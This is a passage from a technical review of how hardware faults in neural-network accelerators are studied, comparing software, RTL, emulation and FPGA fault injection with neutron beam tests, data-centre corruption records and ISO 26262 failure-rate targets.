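A program that runs a network on a desktop computer contains the weights and activations, but not most of the accelerator. It has no register that holds the right-shift setting, no circuit that fetches the next weights, and no scheduler that assigns calculations to the processing elements. A campaign that flips single bits in weights or activations will therefore never reproduce the effect of a corrupted shift setting on a whole layer, however many bits it flips.

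The 2017 study shows how an analysis can omit such parts. Li and colleagues excluded the accelerator's control logic, reasoning that the host processor does most of the scheduling. They also excluded the host processor, the main memory and the connections between them, because their subject was the accelerator. Both choices are reasonable for a research paper, but a developer who relied on the results would have no evidence on scheduling faults anywhere in the system.

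Software injection also simplifies faults in the arithmetic. If a wire in one multiplier is stuck, every product from that multiplier may be wrong, and the affected activations depend on how the chip distributes the work. Flipping one bit in one activation does not reproduce that pattern. The method also covers only wrong outputs, not faults that make the chip stop or finish too late, because the program always completes its calculation.

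Fault injection experiments also often use a different number format from the hardware. The campaigns on LeNet, YOLO, ResNet8 and the DeiT transformers used 32-bit floating point, while many accelerators calculate with 8-bit integers, which have no exponent bits. Bires and colleagues expect their sampling method to work for integer formats but have not yet tested this. They also state that they did not set out to assess whether single-bit flips are realistic.

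Some researchers try to make software fault injection more realistic by first simulating faults in the hardware, recording the patterns of wrong values that result, and then injecting those patterns in software. Ruospo and colleagues consider this an improvement but point out that the patterns depend on the chip's architecture and on how it schedules the network. A developer therefore cannot take patterns from one accelerator and apply them to another.

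## Fault injection in hardware models and on running chips

Researchers reproduce faults that software injection misses by changing the instructions a chip executes, a model of its circuits, or a running chip. Methods that work closer to the circuits can reproduce more kinds of fault, but they usually take longer and often require design data that chip makers rarely share.

| Level | What the researcher changes | What this adds to software injection | Example of the time needed |
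|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A register that a running program uses | Wrong memory addresses, crashes | About 1.7 times a normal run |
| Register-transfer level (RTL) | A register or signal in a chosen clock cycle | Control signals, values passed between cells | 76 minutes for one layer |
| Gates | The output of one logic gate | Faults inside a multiplier or decoder | Longer than at RTL |
| Emulation | The same as at RTL or gate level, on special hardware | The same, together with the real driver software | 84 seconds for one small image |
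| Configuration memory | A bit that defines a circuit in an FPGA | Changed wiring and logic | 10.5 seconds per fault |

An RTL description specifies what every register in the chip will hold after each clock cycle. Design tools later translate it into logic gates. A multiplication that takes one line at RTL becomes hundreds of gates, and a stuck wire between two of them can distort the product in ways that flipping a single register cannot reproduce. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) mention attempts to speed up gate-level analysis by training a model to predict how faults spread, but they found none that connects easily to a complete neural network.

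### Instructions on a graphics processor

The internal design of a modern graphics processor is secret, but its instruction set is usually available. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers that instructions read on an Nvidia A100. They ran six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. These models are transformers, like many newer vision networks, though they are not used to detect pedestrians.

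A single bit flip crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of the runs on average. Crashes were much more common than silent errors for most bit positions. Flips in the lower bits caused a crash in about 17% of the runs and silently changed the text in less than 1%. The exception was the top exponent bit, where flips caused silent errors in up to 24% of the runs.

Crashes are common because a processor's registers hold memory addresses as well as data, and a wrong address often points to memory that the program is not allowed to use. If the wrong address is valid, the program continues with misplaced data. Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent errors and attributed 11% to wrong addresses. In one case, the processor calculated the right value but wrote it to the wrong place.

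A car can detect a crash with a simple timer, but it then has no working perception until the network restarts.

Instruction-level injection does not reach the circuits that schedule instructions or move them through the processor. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) uses this method because RTL simulation is too slow for large models, and acknowledges that instruction-level injection does not fully reproduce real intermittent faults.

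### Register groups in a systolic array

Jonckers and colleagues simulated their accelerator's systolic array, a grid of cells, at RTL with 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 cells. In each of 10 million runs, they flipped the bit stored in one randomly chosen flip-flop in a random clock cycle. They drew the inputs at random from a distribution typical of neural networks, so that the results would not depend on a particular network.

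Jonckers and colleagues divided the registers into eight groups and measured how often a fault reached the accelerator's output and how large the error was. Faults in the 8-bit registers after the rounding step often reached the output but caused small errors on average. Faults in the 32-bit registers for partial sums and totals reached the output less often but caused the largest errors. These 32-bit registers also contain most of the flip-flops, so they recommend protecting them first. A wrong activation usually caused a small error, but it could enter the sums of several columns as it moved across the grid, so it was more likely to affect the output of a larger grid.

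For *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, the same group replaced the random numbers with three small trained networks. Faults in the registers after rounding now caused hardly any wrong classifications. The accumulators were the most vulnerable, but the risk depended heavily on the network:

| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Accumulator faults that change the answer |
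|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, handwritten digits | 96.9% | up to about 25% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.6% | up to about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small colour photographs | 70.8% | up to about 30% |

The two LeNets differ by a factor of twelve on the same hardware. The researchers suspect that the less accurate network has smaller margins between its answers, so a smaller numerical error can change the result. A chip maker could publish how often a fault in each register group reaches the output of the array, but not how often it does harm, because that depends on the network. Neither study covers the memories or the control logic.

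### Stalls in a particle detector

Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, concentrated on faults that stop an accelerator. Their network runs on an FPGA in the Belle II particle physics experiment, where it helps decide which collisions to record. The whole decision must take no more than 4.4 microseconds. They injected 1.44 million upsets into the design's 211,245 signals and looked for stalls, runs that took too long, and output that the next device could not read. They did not count wrong numbers in readable output.

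Testing every signal separately would have taken about 488 days, even with simulations running in parallel. The researchers therefore injected an upset every 1.846 microseconds on average, far more often than radiation would cause one. Almost every run of the full design failed, after about 24 upsets on average. The results show which blocks are more fragile, but not how often the design would fail in service.

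They also show that the measured time to failure depends heavily on where engineers check for failures. With the existing checks, which covered only the network block and the final output, the average appeared to be 110 microseconds. When the researchers also checked the connections between the blocks, they noticed stalls sooner, and the average fell to 44 microseconds. A stall can also appear in a different block from the fault that caused it. In a third of the runs with faults at a high rate in the block after the network, data backed up and the network's own output appeared to have stopped. To assign failures to the right row of an FMEDA, engineers would need to inject faults into each block separately, as this team did.

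Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a review of 139 papers that found both stalls and control logic understudied. They also describe a 2021 experiment in which Xu and colleagues tested an FPGA accelerator with stuck bits. Stalls, timeouts and early terminations were more common in that experiment than losses of accuracy.

### Nvidia's open accelerator in an emulator

Nvidia has published the design of its NVDLA accelerator, so outsiders can inject faults into its circuits. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues ran the design on an emulator connected to a simulated processor with Linux and Nvidia's driver. The accelerator ran ResNet18, a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. They used a safety-analysis tool to select critical signals in the circuits for convolution, pooling and activation functions. The accompanying slides of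 the same title (Makram, Nabil and colleagues) give the number of signals and registers as 1,500. A control program kept each fault in place while the network ran.

The study reports an "accuracy loss" of about 10% with one fault and 95% with 32 simultaneous faults. The term is probably wrong, because with ten classes a network that ignores the image still gets about one answer in ten right, so accuracy could hardly fall by 95%. The paper also calls the 10% a detection rate, which suggests that the figures are the share of faulty runs whose result differed from the fault-free one.

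Nabil and colleagues conclude that the accelerator tolerates isolated faults but becomes increasingly vulnerable to several at once. One would expect this even if the faults acted independently, and there is no sign in this experiment or the one on language models that faults make each other worse. If each fault has a 10% chance of changing the result, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. For the language models, given the 21.7% for one flip, independent flips would give 86% for eight, and Chai and colleagues measured 85.6%.

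The case of 32 faults is also unrealistic unless they have a common cause, such as a dip in the supply voltage. A chip with a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT averages one fault in about 114 years of operation. The single-fault result is more useful, but it applies only to signals that the tool had selected as critical, so engineers could not multiply it by the raw fault rate of the whole chip.

Makram and colleagues report that injecting 1,000 faults took one day with this set-up and would have taken two weeks if the emulator had also run the processor. One inference took 84 seconds, so a day allowed only about one image for each of the 1,000 faults.

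### Fourteen networks on an AMD processing unit

AMD supplies its Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU) as a ready-made FPGA design and keeps the details secret. Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, could still test it by changing the FPGA's configuration memory. They identified the part of this memory that the DPU occupies, flipped one random bit in it, loaded the altered circuit onto the chip and ran a network on 500 ImageNet photographs. They did this for 5,000 bits with each of 14 image classifiers. Each fault took 10.5 seconds to test, including 9.4 seconds to reload the chip, and all the tests took roughly three days on three boards.

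For comparison, they also injected faults into the same networks in software, by flipping one bit in a weight or holding one bit of an activation at 1.

| Effect on the 500 answers | Configuration bit on the chip | Weight bit in software | Activation bit in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only the confidence changes | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| 1 to 50 answers change | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
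| More than 50 answers change | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| The chip halts or crashes | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software campaigns tend to underestimate the impact of faults. This is true when counting only faults that had some effect. Of these, 98% on the chip changed at least one answer or stopped the chip, compared with 50% for weights and 25% for activations. But as a share of all injected faults, the chip has the lowest rate, at about 14%, compared with 50% for weights and 19% for activations.

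The comparison is also uneven. The software versions used 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the chip used 8-bit integers. Many configuration bits control nothing, even in parts of the FPGA that the design uses, so flipping them has no effect. When a flip alters the circuit, the fault remains until the chip reloads its configuration. Buccellato and colleagues suggest that software injection may still be a valid approximation for faults in data.

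The faults on the chip had similar effects in all 14 networks, from MobileNetV2 with 3.5 million parameters to VGG19 with 144 million, whereas the effects in software varied widely between networks. One likely reason is that every layer uses the broken circuit, which corrupts so many values that the network's tolerance hardly matters. Another possible reason is that the researchers used the same 5,000 configuration faults for every network, which would make the results more alike. If the first explanation is right, a developer could not use the tolerance measured in software to argue that the network tolerates faults in the FPGA's configuration.

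### Hybrid methods

A single transient fault affects only a small part of one inference, so only that part needs detailed simulation. Tonetto and colleagues run the network in PyTorch until it reaches the affected layer. They pass one small block of the matrix multiplication to an RTL model of the array, inject the fault there, and return the result to PyTorch. They leave out the rest of the chip, including its processor and memories. Simulating the first layer of ResNet50 on an 8×8 array took 76 minutes with the whole chip and about six seconds with the array alone. A complete injection campaign took only 6% longer on average than one in software.

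Taheri, Daneshtalab and colleagues (2024), in *SAFFIRA*, do without RTL altogether and describe the array with equations. To multiply two matrices, each cell follows the rule

new total = old total + a × b

where a and b are the numbers that have just arrived from two neighbouring cells. The total stays in the cell, while a moves on along the row and b along the column. If the researcher changes one value of a, the equations carry the error on to the cells that receive it next, as the wires in a real array would.

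The longer version of the study, *SAFFIRA A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Systolic-Array DNN Accelerators* (Pappalardo, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025), reports 16.3 simulations per second with the equations, compared with 5.8 for an earlier hybrid method and 0.007 for RTL. At these rates, simulating 9,604 faults with one image each would take about ten minutes with the equations and 16 days at RTL.

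The study's results on vulnerability are less reliable. It defines one type of error as a change in the top answer and a more serious type as a new top answer from outside the original top five. Every error of the second type is also one of the first, yet the study reports more of the second. Tonetto and colleagues also point out that the equations leave out the array's control signals and some of its connections.

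Their own RTL model includes two control signals in each cell. The first indicates that new data have arrived, and if it wrongly drops to 0, the cell misses one addition. The second makes the cell take over the total from the cell above, which should happen only before and after a calculation. If it wrongly switches to 1 during a calculation, the error travels down the column and corrupts the totals in all the cells below, so this fault is more harmful near the top of the array.

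### Why the levels disagree

Tonetto and colleagues also ran the same ten networks with faults injected purely in software. All ten used 8-bit integers, so this comparison is fairer than the one on the AMD unit. The share of faults that changed the top answer was:

| | Injected in software | Injected in the RTL array |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 1.36% | 0.47% |
| Average of two vision transformers (DeiT) | 9.49% | 0.88% |
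| Average of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% |

Software injection gave higher figures for every network, by a factor of about three for the convolutional networks and almost eleven for the transformers. The transformers looked far more vulnerable than any other network in software, but in the RTL array MobileNetV2, a convolutional network, was slightly more vulnerable than either transformer. The transformer results cover only the attention blocks and the final classification layer.

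The results differ mainly because hardware masks some faults before they reach a value visible to software. If a weight register holds a wrong number while the incoming activation is zero, the product is still zero. The fault also disappears if the register loads a new value before anything uses the old one. A software tool bypasses this masking by writing the error straight into the layer's data.

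A fault in other parts of the chip does more damage than the version injected in software. A flipped control signal corrupts a column of totals, and a changed connection in an FPGA can corrupt values in every layer. The circuit's design also affects how it fails. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe a study of several FPGA circuits for matrix multiplication. Circuits with a lot of control logic failed mainly by timing out, while heavily pipelined ones, which process data in a steady stream, mostly produced single wrong values.

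These differences are large enough to decide whether a chip meets its target. For a component with a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT, a harmful share of 2.98% gives about 30 FIT, which is above the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT, while a share of 0.55% gives 5.5 FIT, which is below it. The higher figure, which comes from software, is conservative only for faults in the data and does not include stalls, misplaced data or broken wiring.

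### The level that fits ISO 26262

Nabil and colleagues argue that software models of hardware are not enough to show compliance with ISO 26262, because they simplify the circuits and faults may spread differently in them than in the real hardware. They all work for Siemens, which sells the emulator they used, but Part 11 supports their view. It requires coverage claims to match the fault models behind them, and stuck signals and flipped registers can be modelled only in a description of the circuit. An RTL or gate-level model of the actual chip, whether simulated or emulated, therefore comes closest to what Part 11 expects. For an accelerator on an FPGA, developers would also have to inject faults into the configuration memory.

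An RTL description alone is not quite enough to calculate failure rates, because it does not show how large or sensitive the corresponding circuits will be. Sotiropoulos and colleagues therefore treated all signals as equally likely to be hit. Engineers need the finished layout and measured rates to weight the results.

A full campaign on a large chip would take far too long. The network in the earlier stop sign example had to detect at least 95% of the signs, and measuring such a rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 images. The NVDLA emulator took 84 seconds per image, so at that speed testing one fault would take 43 hours, and testing a sample of 9,604 faults would take about 47 years. The images in the NVDLA experiment were also much smaller than those from a car's camera.

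Developers can save time by using several emulators and by stopping a run as soon as the fault has clearly vanished. Hybrid methods save much more time, but the ones described here cover only the array. Faults in the controller and the memory interfaces, which software injection reproduces worst, still require slow simulation of a larger part of the chip.

Access is another obstacle to RTL fault injection, which needs both the chip maker's RTL description and the car maker's network and test images.

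## Radiation tests and in-service records

A radiation test exposes a running chip to a beam of particles. The particles hit at random, so faults can occur in any circuit, including those whose design the manufacturer keeps secret. The test also measures how often faults occur, which fault injection cannot do because researchers choose the faults.

### How a beam test works

Several of the tests described here took place at ChipIr, a beamline at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England whose neutrons have energies similar to those in the atmosphere. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, report a flux of 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. The flux at sea level is about 13 per square centimetre per hour, so a minute in the beam delivers as many neutrons as 1,844 years at sea level.

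The chip repeatedly runs the same network on known images. A computer outside the beam compares each output with the correct one and restarts the board if the board stops responding. The researchers count silent errors and crashes separately and divide each count by the fluence, the number of particles that passed through each square centimetre during the test. Each result is a cross-section for the whole chip running that network, rather than for a single memory bit, and already accounts for masking.

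The beam must be weak enough that two particles rarely disturb the same inference. This almost never happens outdoors, so results from a stronger beam would not scale accurately to outdoor conditions. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs.

### From 46 wrong labels to a failure rate

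Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023), in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, tested AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), the FPGA accelerator that Buccellato and colleagues examined by altering its configuration memory. It ran an 8-bit version of ResNet-50, an image classifier, for three hours and received 5.55 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. Of the 5,985 runs, 2,964 gave exactly the right output. The others scale as follows:

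| Outcome | Runs | Cross-section | FIT at sea level | FIT at 40,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output changed, label still the same | 2,886 | 5.20 × 10⁻⁸ cm² | 676 | 338,000 |
| Wrong label | 46 | 8.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² | 10.8 | 5,400 |
| Crash | 89 | 1.60 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 20.8 | 10,400 |

For the wrong labels, 46 divided by 5.55 × 10¹⁰ is 8.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². Multiplying by 13 neutrons per hour and by a billion hours gives 10.8 FIT. For cruise altitude, the study assumes 500 times the flux at sea level. At that altitude, one accelerator would have an error of some kind about every four months, but a wrong label or a crash only every 87 months. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives the four months as a sea-level figure.)

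The rate of wrong labels is close to the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for all the hardware behind an ASIL D safety goal. With only 46 wrong labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 14 FIT, so the test can't establish whether the accelerator's rate is above or below 10 FIT. Narrowing the margin of error to about 10% would require nearly 400 wrong labels, or about 25 hours of beam time.

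The figures are for an unprotected accelerator. The researchers switched off scrubbing, a function that continuously checks and repairs the FPGA's configuration memory, because otherwise almost every classification would have run without an upset in that memory. Half of all runs produced a changed output, so some runs probably had more than one upset, which makes the scaling less exact.

Agiakatsikas and colleagues also measured how often neutrons flip bits in the FPGA's memories. At sea level, one such upset would occur every 904 months, a rate of about 1,500 FIT. There was therefore roughly one wrong label for every 140 upsets, or 0.7%. This is within the range of 0.15% to 0.8% that Li and colleagues compiled for 8-bit networks, although the 1,500 FIT includes upsets in memory that the accelerator does not use.

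### Crashes on graphics processors

Results for graphics processors are harder to use because researchers usually publish only relative failure rates, to protect the manufacturers' business information. The manufacturers have absolute rates. *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) explains that Nvidia measures failure rates to decide how much error-correcting logic a design needs and to give customers accurate figures. A car maker could therefore obtain data that outside researchers cannot check.

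The 2022 study by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues covered two generations of Nvidia graphics processors, Kepler and the newer Volta. Crashes were more common than silent errors for every network and setting. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues, 2021) found 5.1 times as many crashes as silent errors for the object detector YOLOv3 on a Kepler processor without error correction. YOLOv3 has more than 100 layers, and for each one the host processor launches several small programs on the graphics processor. A corrupted memory address can stop the program during any exchange between the two processors.

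The DPU, by contrast, produced 33 changed outputs for every crash. According to earlier research that Coelho and colleagues cite, errors on Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small dedicated accelerator, are also mostly silent. If only wrong labels count as silent errors, however, the DPU crashed about twice as often as it made a silent error, so a developer who records only accuracy would miss the crashes, which are the more frequent failure.

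### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory generally replaces many silent errors with a smaller number of crashes, because it repairs single wrong bits and stops the program when it finds two in the same word. In the 2021 study of crashes, which covered programs such as sorting and matrix multiplication as well as YOLOv3, silent errors were on average 1.2 times as common as crashes on Kepler without error correction. With it, crashes were 2.2 times as common as silent errors. On Volta, silent errors were 4.1 times as common as crashes without error correction, and crashes were 2.7 times as common as silent errors with it. The crash figure for Volta is probably too high for the processor alone, because the main memory next to it was also in the beam.

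For neural networks, most of the errors that error correction removes would have been harmless anyway. The 2022 study gives the share of silent errors that changed a detection, for instance by adding an object or missing one:

| Network | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 on Kepler | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN on Kepler | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3 on Volta, 16-bit | not tested | 21% |
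| YOLOv3 on Volta, 32-bit | not tested | 27% |

The remaining errors come from unprotected circuits, such as the scheduler that distributes work among the arithmetic units. One particle striking such a circuit can corrupt a whole block of a layer's output, which the network is much less likely to mask than a single wrong value.

The paper is less clear about how much error correction reduced the number of changed detections. It states that the silent error rate was "21%, 13.6%, and 22% less" for YOLOv1, Faster R-CNN and ResNet. Taken literally, these figures would mean that error correction made changed detections about six times as frequent for YOLOv1, which is implausible. If the rates instead fell *to* 21% and 13.6% of their former values, changed detections became somewhat more frequent for YOLOv1 and about a third less frequent for Faster R-CNN. This reading fits the paper's conclusion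 that error correction hardly reduces the errors that matter.

Classifiers seem to tolerate more errors than detectors. On the DPU, 1.6% of the changed outputs had the wrong label. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) tested a small network that reads handwritten digits and found that about 4% of the silent errors were not tolerable. A detector can fail in more ways because it must find every object as well as label it.

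Coelho and colleagues tested six vision transformers on the Coral accelerator. A model with 16 attention heads, which relate image patches to each other, had five times the error rate of a smaller model with eight. The transformer layers produced the most errors, but errors in the first step, which converts the image patches into numbers, were more likely to change the label. Protecting the part with the highest error rate may therefore not prevent the most wrong labels.

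### Block errors in a weight memory

*Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors for the Reliability Assessment* (Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues, 2021) reports a beam test of the memory chip that held the weights of LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network. The chip was a 64-megabit DRAM without error correction. Besides flipped and stuck bits, the researchers observed block errors, in which a temporary malfunction in the chip's control circuits corrupted up to 2,048 addresses at once.

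| Fault | Published rate at sea level | Rate for the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit | 0.39 FIT per megabit | 25 FIT |
| Stuck bit | 0.20 FIT per megabit | 13 FIT |
| Block error | 0.58 FIT per chip | 0.6 FIT |

Block errors make up only about 1.5% of these faults, but the researchers found them in four of the six completed runs that ended with a changed accuracy. In one of those four, accuracy rose slightly because the fault corrected two of the network's mistakes. The researchers later replayed 37 recorded block errors in software. Seven made the 32-bit floating-point network misread every subsequent digit, compared with four for the 16-bit integer version and one for the 8-bit integer version.

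A fault-injection campaign that injects only single-bit flips would leave out block errors. According to Matana Luza and colleagues, error-correcting codes would not stop block errors, because these errors affect more than one bit in a word.

The earlier estimate for 100 million weights assumed a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit. The DRAM's measured value for flipped bits was 35 times smaller, which would lower the estimated upset rate at sea level from 10,400 FIT to about 300 FIT. But Agiakatsikas and colleagues measured 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm² in one of their processor's caches, more than twice the assumed value.

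### Heavy ions and protons

Accelerators for spacecraft undergo similar tests with other particles. In September 2025, NASA exposed the SAKURA-II accelerator to heavy ions (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*). The team opened the chip's package and thinned the silicon to a tenth of a millimetre. The accelerator then classified one picture of a cat repeatedly while the team plotted its confidence scores, which stay flat unless there is a fault.

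This method let the team distinguish errors that vanished at the next inference from those that persisted until a restart. The brief errors probably disappeared because the chip reloaded its data from memory outside the beam. Most runs ended when the accelerator stopped communicating with its host. Engineers testing automotive chips could use the same plots to distinguish a wrong activation from a wrong weight or setting.

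NASA's rates do not apply to cars or airliners, because the atmosphere stops heavy ions from space. Heavy ions also act differently from neutrons. An ion leaves a dense trail of charge wherever it passes through the chip, whereas a neutron has no charge and causes an upset only if it hits an atomic nucleus.

Protons are a closer substitute for neutrons. In tests listed by Agiakatsikas and colleagues, protons and neutrons gave almost the same cross-section for the FPGA's configuration memory, 3.3 and 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² per bit. A memory cell's sensitivity to protons may therefore also apply to neutrons, but a failure rate calculated for an orbit does not apply to cars or aircraft, because the particle flux in orbit is different. The results also depend on what the circuit computes during the test. Azimi, Vacca and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-Domain SEU Corruption in FPGA-Based AI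 Accelerators for Space Applications*, irradiated circuits that calculate functions such as square roots, so despite the title their results do not show how a neural network masks faults.

### How far injection predictions miss

The broadest comparison of beam tests and injection is Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, which covers 15 programs, including two versions of YOLO. The researchers first measured error rates in the beam for small test programs that repeat a single instruction, such as a multiplication. Using injection, they then estimated how often an error in each instruction reaches the output of a complete program. The predicted failure rate is essentially

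predicted FIT = Σ (use of the unit × its measured FIT × probability that an error reaches the output)

with a correction for how many calculations run in parallel.

For most programs, the predicted rate of silent errors was within a factor of five of the rate measured in the beam. Crashes were orders of magnitude more frequent than predicted, because most start in schedulers, queues and other circuits that the injection tools cannot reach. Even a factor of five is a large uncertainty for a safety case, since a prediction of 4 FIT could mean a true rate of 20. The method also requires beam data, so its accuracy does not show that injection can replace beam tests.

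Injection can also underestimate how serious the errors are. The 2022 study by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compared the share of errors that changed YOLOv3's detections. For the 16-bit version of the network, injecting only single flipped bits gave a share 3.5 times lower than injecting a mixture of four fault types. For the 32-bit version, it was 8.7 times lower. The mixture included faults that corrupt 32 parallel calculations at once, and it gave a share close to the one measured in the beam test.

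The agreement has two weaknesses. To save time, the researchers injected faults only on video frames in which the beam had already changed a detection, and these frames are probably more sensitive than average. The result also depends on the proportions of the four fault types. It is still strong evidence that single flipped bits are too mild a fault model for this processor, but it only weakly supports this particular mixture.

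These mismatches are in the opposite direction to the one Tonetto and colleagues found, where software injection gave higher failure rates than a circuit model. Their comparison covered only the array of arithmetic cells, whereas the beam also reaches the schedulers and other control circuits. Because the error can go either way, a developer can't correct a software result with a fixed multiplier.

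Fault injection came closest to the beam results when researchers took the faults from beam data. Matana Luza and colleagues reproduced several failures from their beam tests, such as a network that returned only zeros. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* also combines the two methods, with more than 70 hours of beam time and 600 hours of software simulation for 12 vision transformers.

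### Silent data corruption in data centres

A beam test covers only faults caused by particles. Engineers need records from many chips over long periods to study wear and manufacturing defects. The largest published records come from data centres.

*Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques* (2022) estimates that neutrons would cause about one silent error a day in the whole Titan supercomputer. This figure is calculated from earlier beam data and is not a count of observed errors.

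Many of the errors that data-centre operators have traced came from defective processors. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. As a result, a program treated files as empty and lost data without an error message. Google's engineers reported the same year that they found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Alibaba tested more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that 3.61 in 10,000 produced silent errors. In 2025, Meta put the figure at about one device in 1,000.

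These figures are shares of defective devices, so they can't be entered in an FMEDA as failure rates per hour. Data from one large training run give a rough hourly rate. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 graphics processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. Over about 21 million processor-hours, that is a rate of 280 FIT. The true rate may be higher, because the six cases include only corruption that someone noticed.

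Neither figure applies directly to cars, because servers run almost continuously and makers usually test automotive chips more strictly before delivery. If Alibaba's share did apply, about 360 cars in a fleet of a million with one such processor each would have a processor that sometimes calculates wrongly. Many of these defects appear only with certain data or at certain temperatures, so a short self-test at start-up could miss them. They also fit neither of the usual fault models, a single random bit flip or a signal that is always stuck.

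### The Airbus A320 action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. Several people were injured, and the crew diverted to Tampa. On 28 November, Airbus said its analysis of a recent event had shown that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft were affected.

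EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the same day. It concerned the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which turns the pilots' or autopilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. Airlines had to replace or modify computers running software version L104 before an aircraft's next flight, though a few positioning flights without passengers were allowed. Most aircraft needed the previous software version reloaded, which took a few hours, but some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

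No learned component was involved. The ELAC runs conventional software that engineers specified and tested line by line.

The cause was less certain than the headlines suggested. In its directive, EASA called the computer malfunction a possible contributing factor, and the link to solar radiation came from Airbus's own analysis, not from an accident investigation authority. Clive Dyer, a space weather specialist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that solar radiation was unremarkable on the day of the flight and suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system instead. The difference hardly matters for the computer, since either source can flip a bit.

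An older software version was enough to fix most of the aircraft. Radiation strikes the hardware just as often with either version, so the newer one must have handled corrupted data less well. In this field's terms, a random hardware fault apparently exposed a systematic one. A software update to a neural network could likewise make it handle corrupted data less well, even if the accelerator and its raw fault rate stayed the same.

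### Accidents and what the logs record

There appears to be no public record of a road or air accident that investigators traced to a hardware fault in a neural network. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because such a fault would be hard to recognise afterwards.

Even with conventional computers, investigators may not find the cause of a fault. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean after a unit that supplies flight data sent false values. More than 100 people were injured. The ATSB had the flight recorder and the unit, and identified the weakness in the flight-control software that let the false values through. It considered whether a particle strike had triggered the fault but did not have enough evidence to confirm or rule it out.

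Car records are usually much poorer. If a car has an event data recorder, US rules require it to store items such as speed, accelerator position and braking in the seconds before a crash, but not the network's outputs, its weights or the number of memory errors. The car's memory is also little help, because a restart usually removes a flipped bit.

Test vehicles often record far more. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its logs showed that the perception system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification. US investigators found that the system had not been designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which is a design problem rather than a hardware fault. To identify a hardware fault, investigators would need the original camera images and the network's recorded outputs. They could run the same images through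 a fault-free copy of the accelerator. A different output would point to a fault in the car, if the accelerator always gives identical results for identical inputs. A checksum of the weights, stored at the moment of the crash, would show whether any of them had changed.

Better logs would also make service history more useful as evidence. If a fleet has no failures in a given number of hours, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate per hour is below three divided by that number. A million cars driven 300 hours a year accumulate 300 million hours, so one year without a dangerous failure would support a claim of less than 10 FIT. This holds only if the manufacturer would have noticed every such failure. If it would recognise only one in ten, the limit rises to 100 FIT, and if it could not recognise any, the record cannot be used to set a limit.

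## Tests of protective measures

Logs rarely reveal a hardware fault afterwards, so a car or aircraft has to deal with the fault during operation. Some protective measures correct the error. Others only detect it, and the system must then react, for instance by repeating the calculation or switching to a backup.

### How quickly a measure must act

Under ISO 26262, the safety mechanism must detect a fault and the system must reach a safe state within the fault tolerant time interval. In the OpenPilot simulations, faults that steered the car to the right led to a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average. Suppose a developer sets the interval at one second, because some hazards arise sooner than the average, and the car needs 0.7 seconds to switch to a backup. Detection can then take at most 0.3 seconds, or nine frames from a camera recording 30 frames per second.

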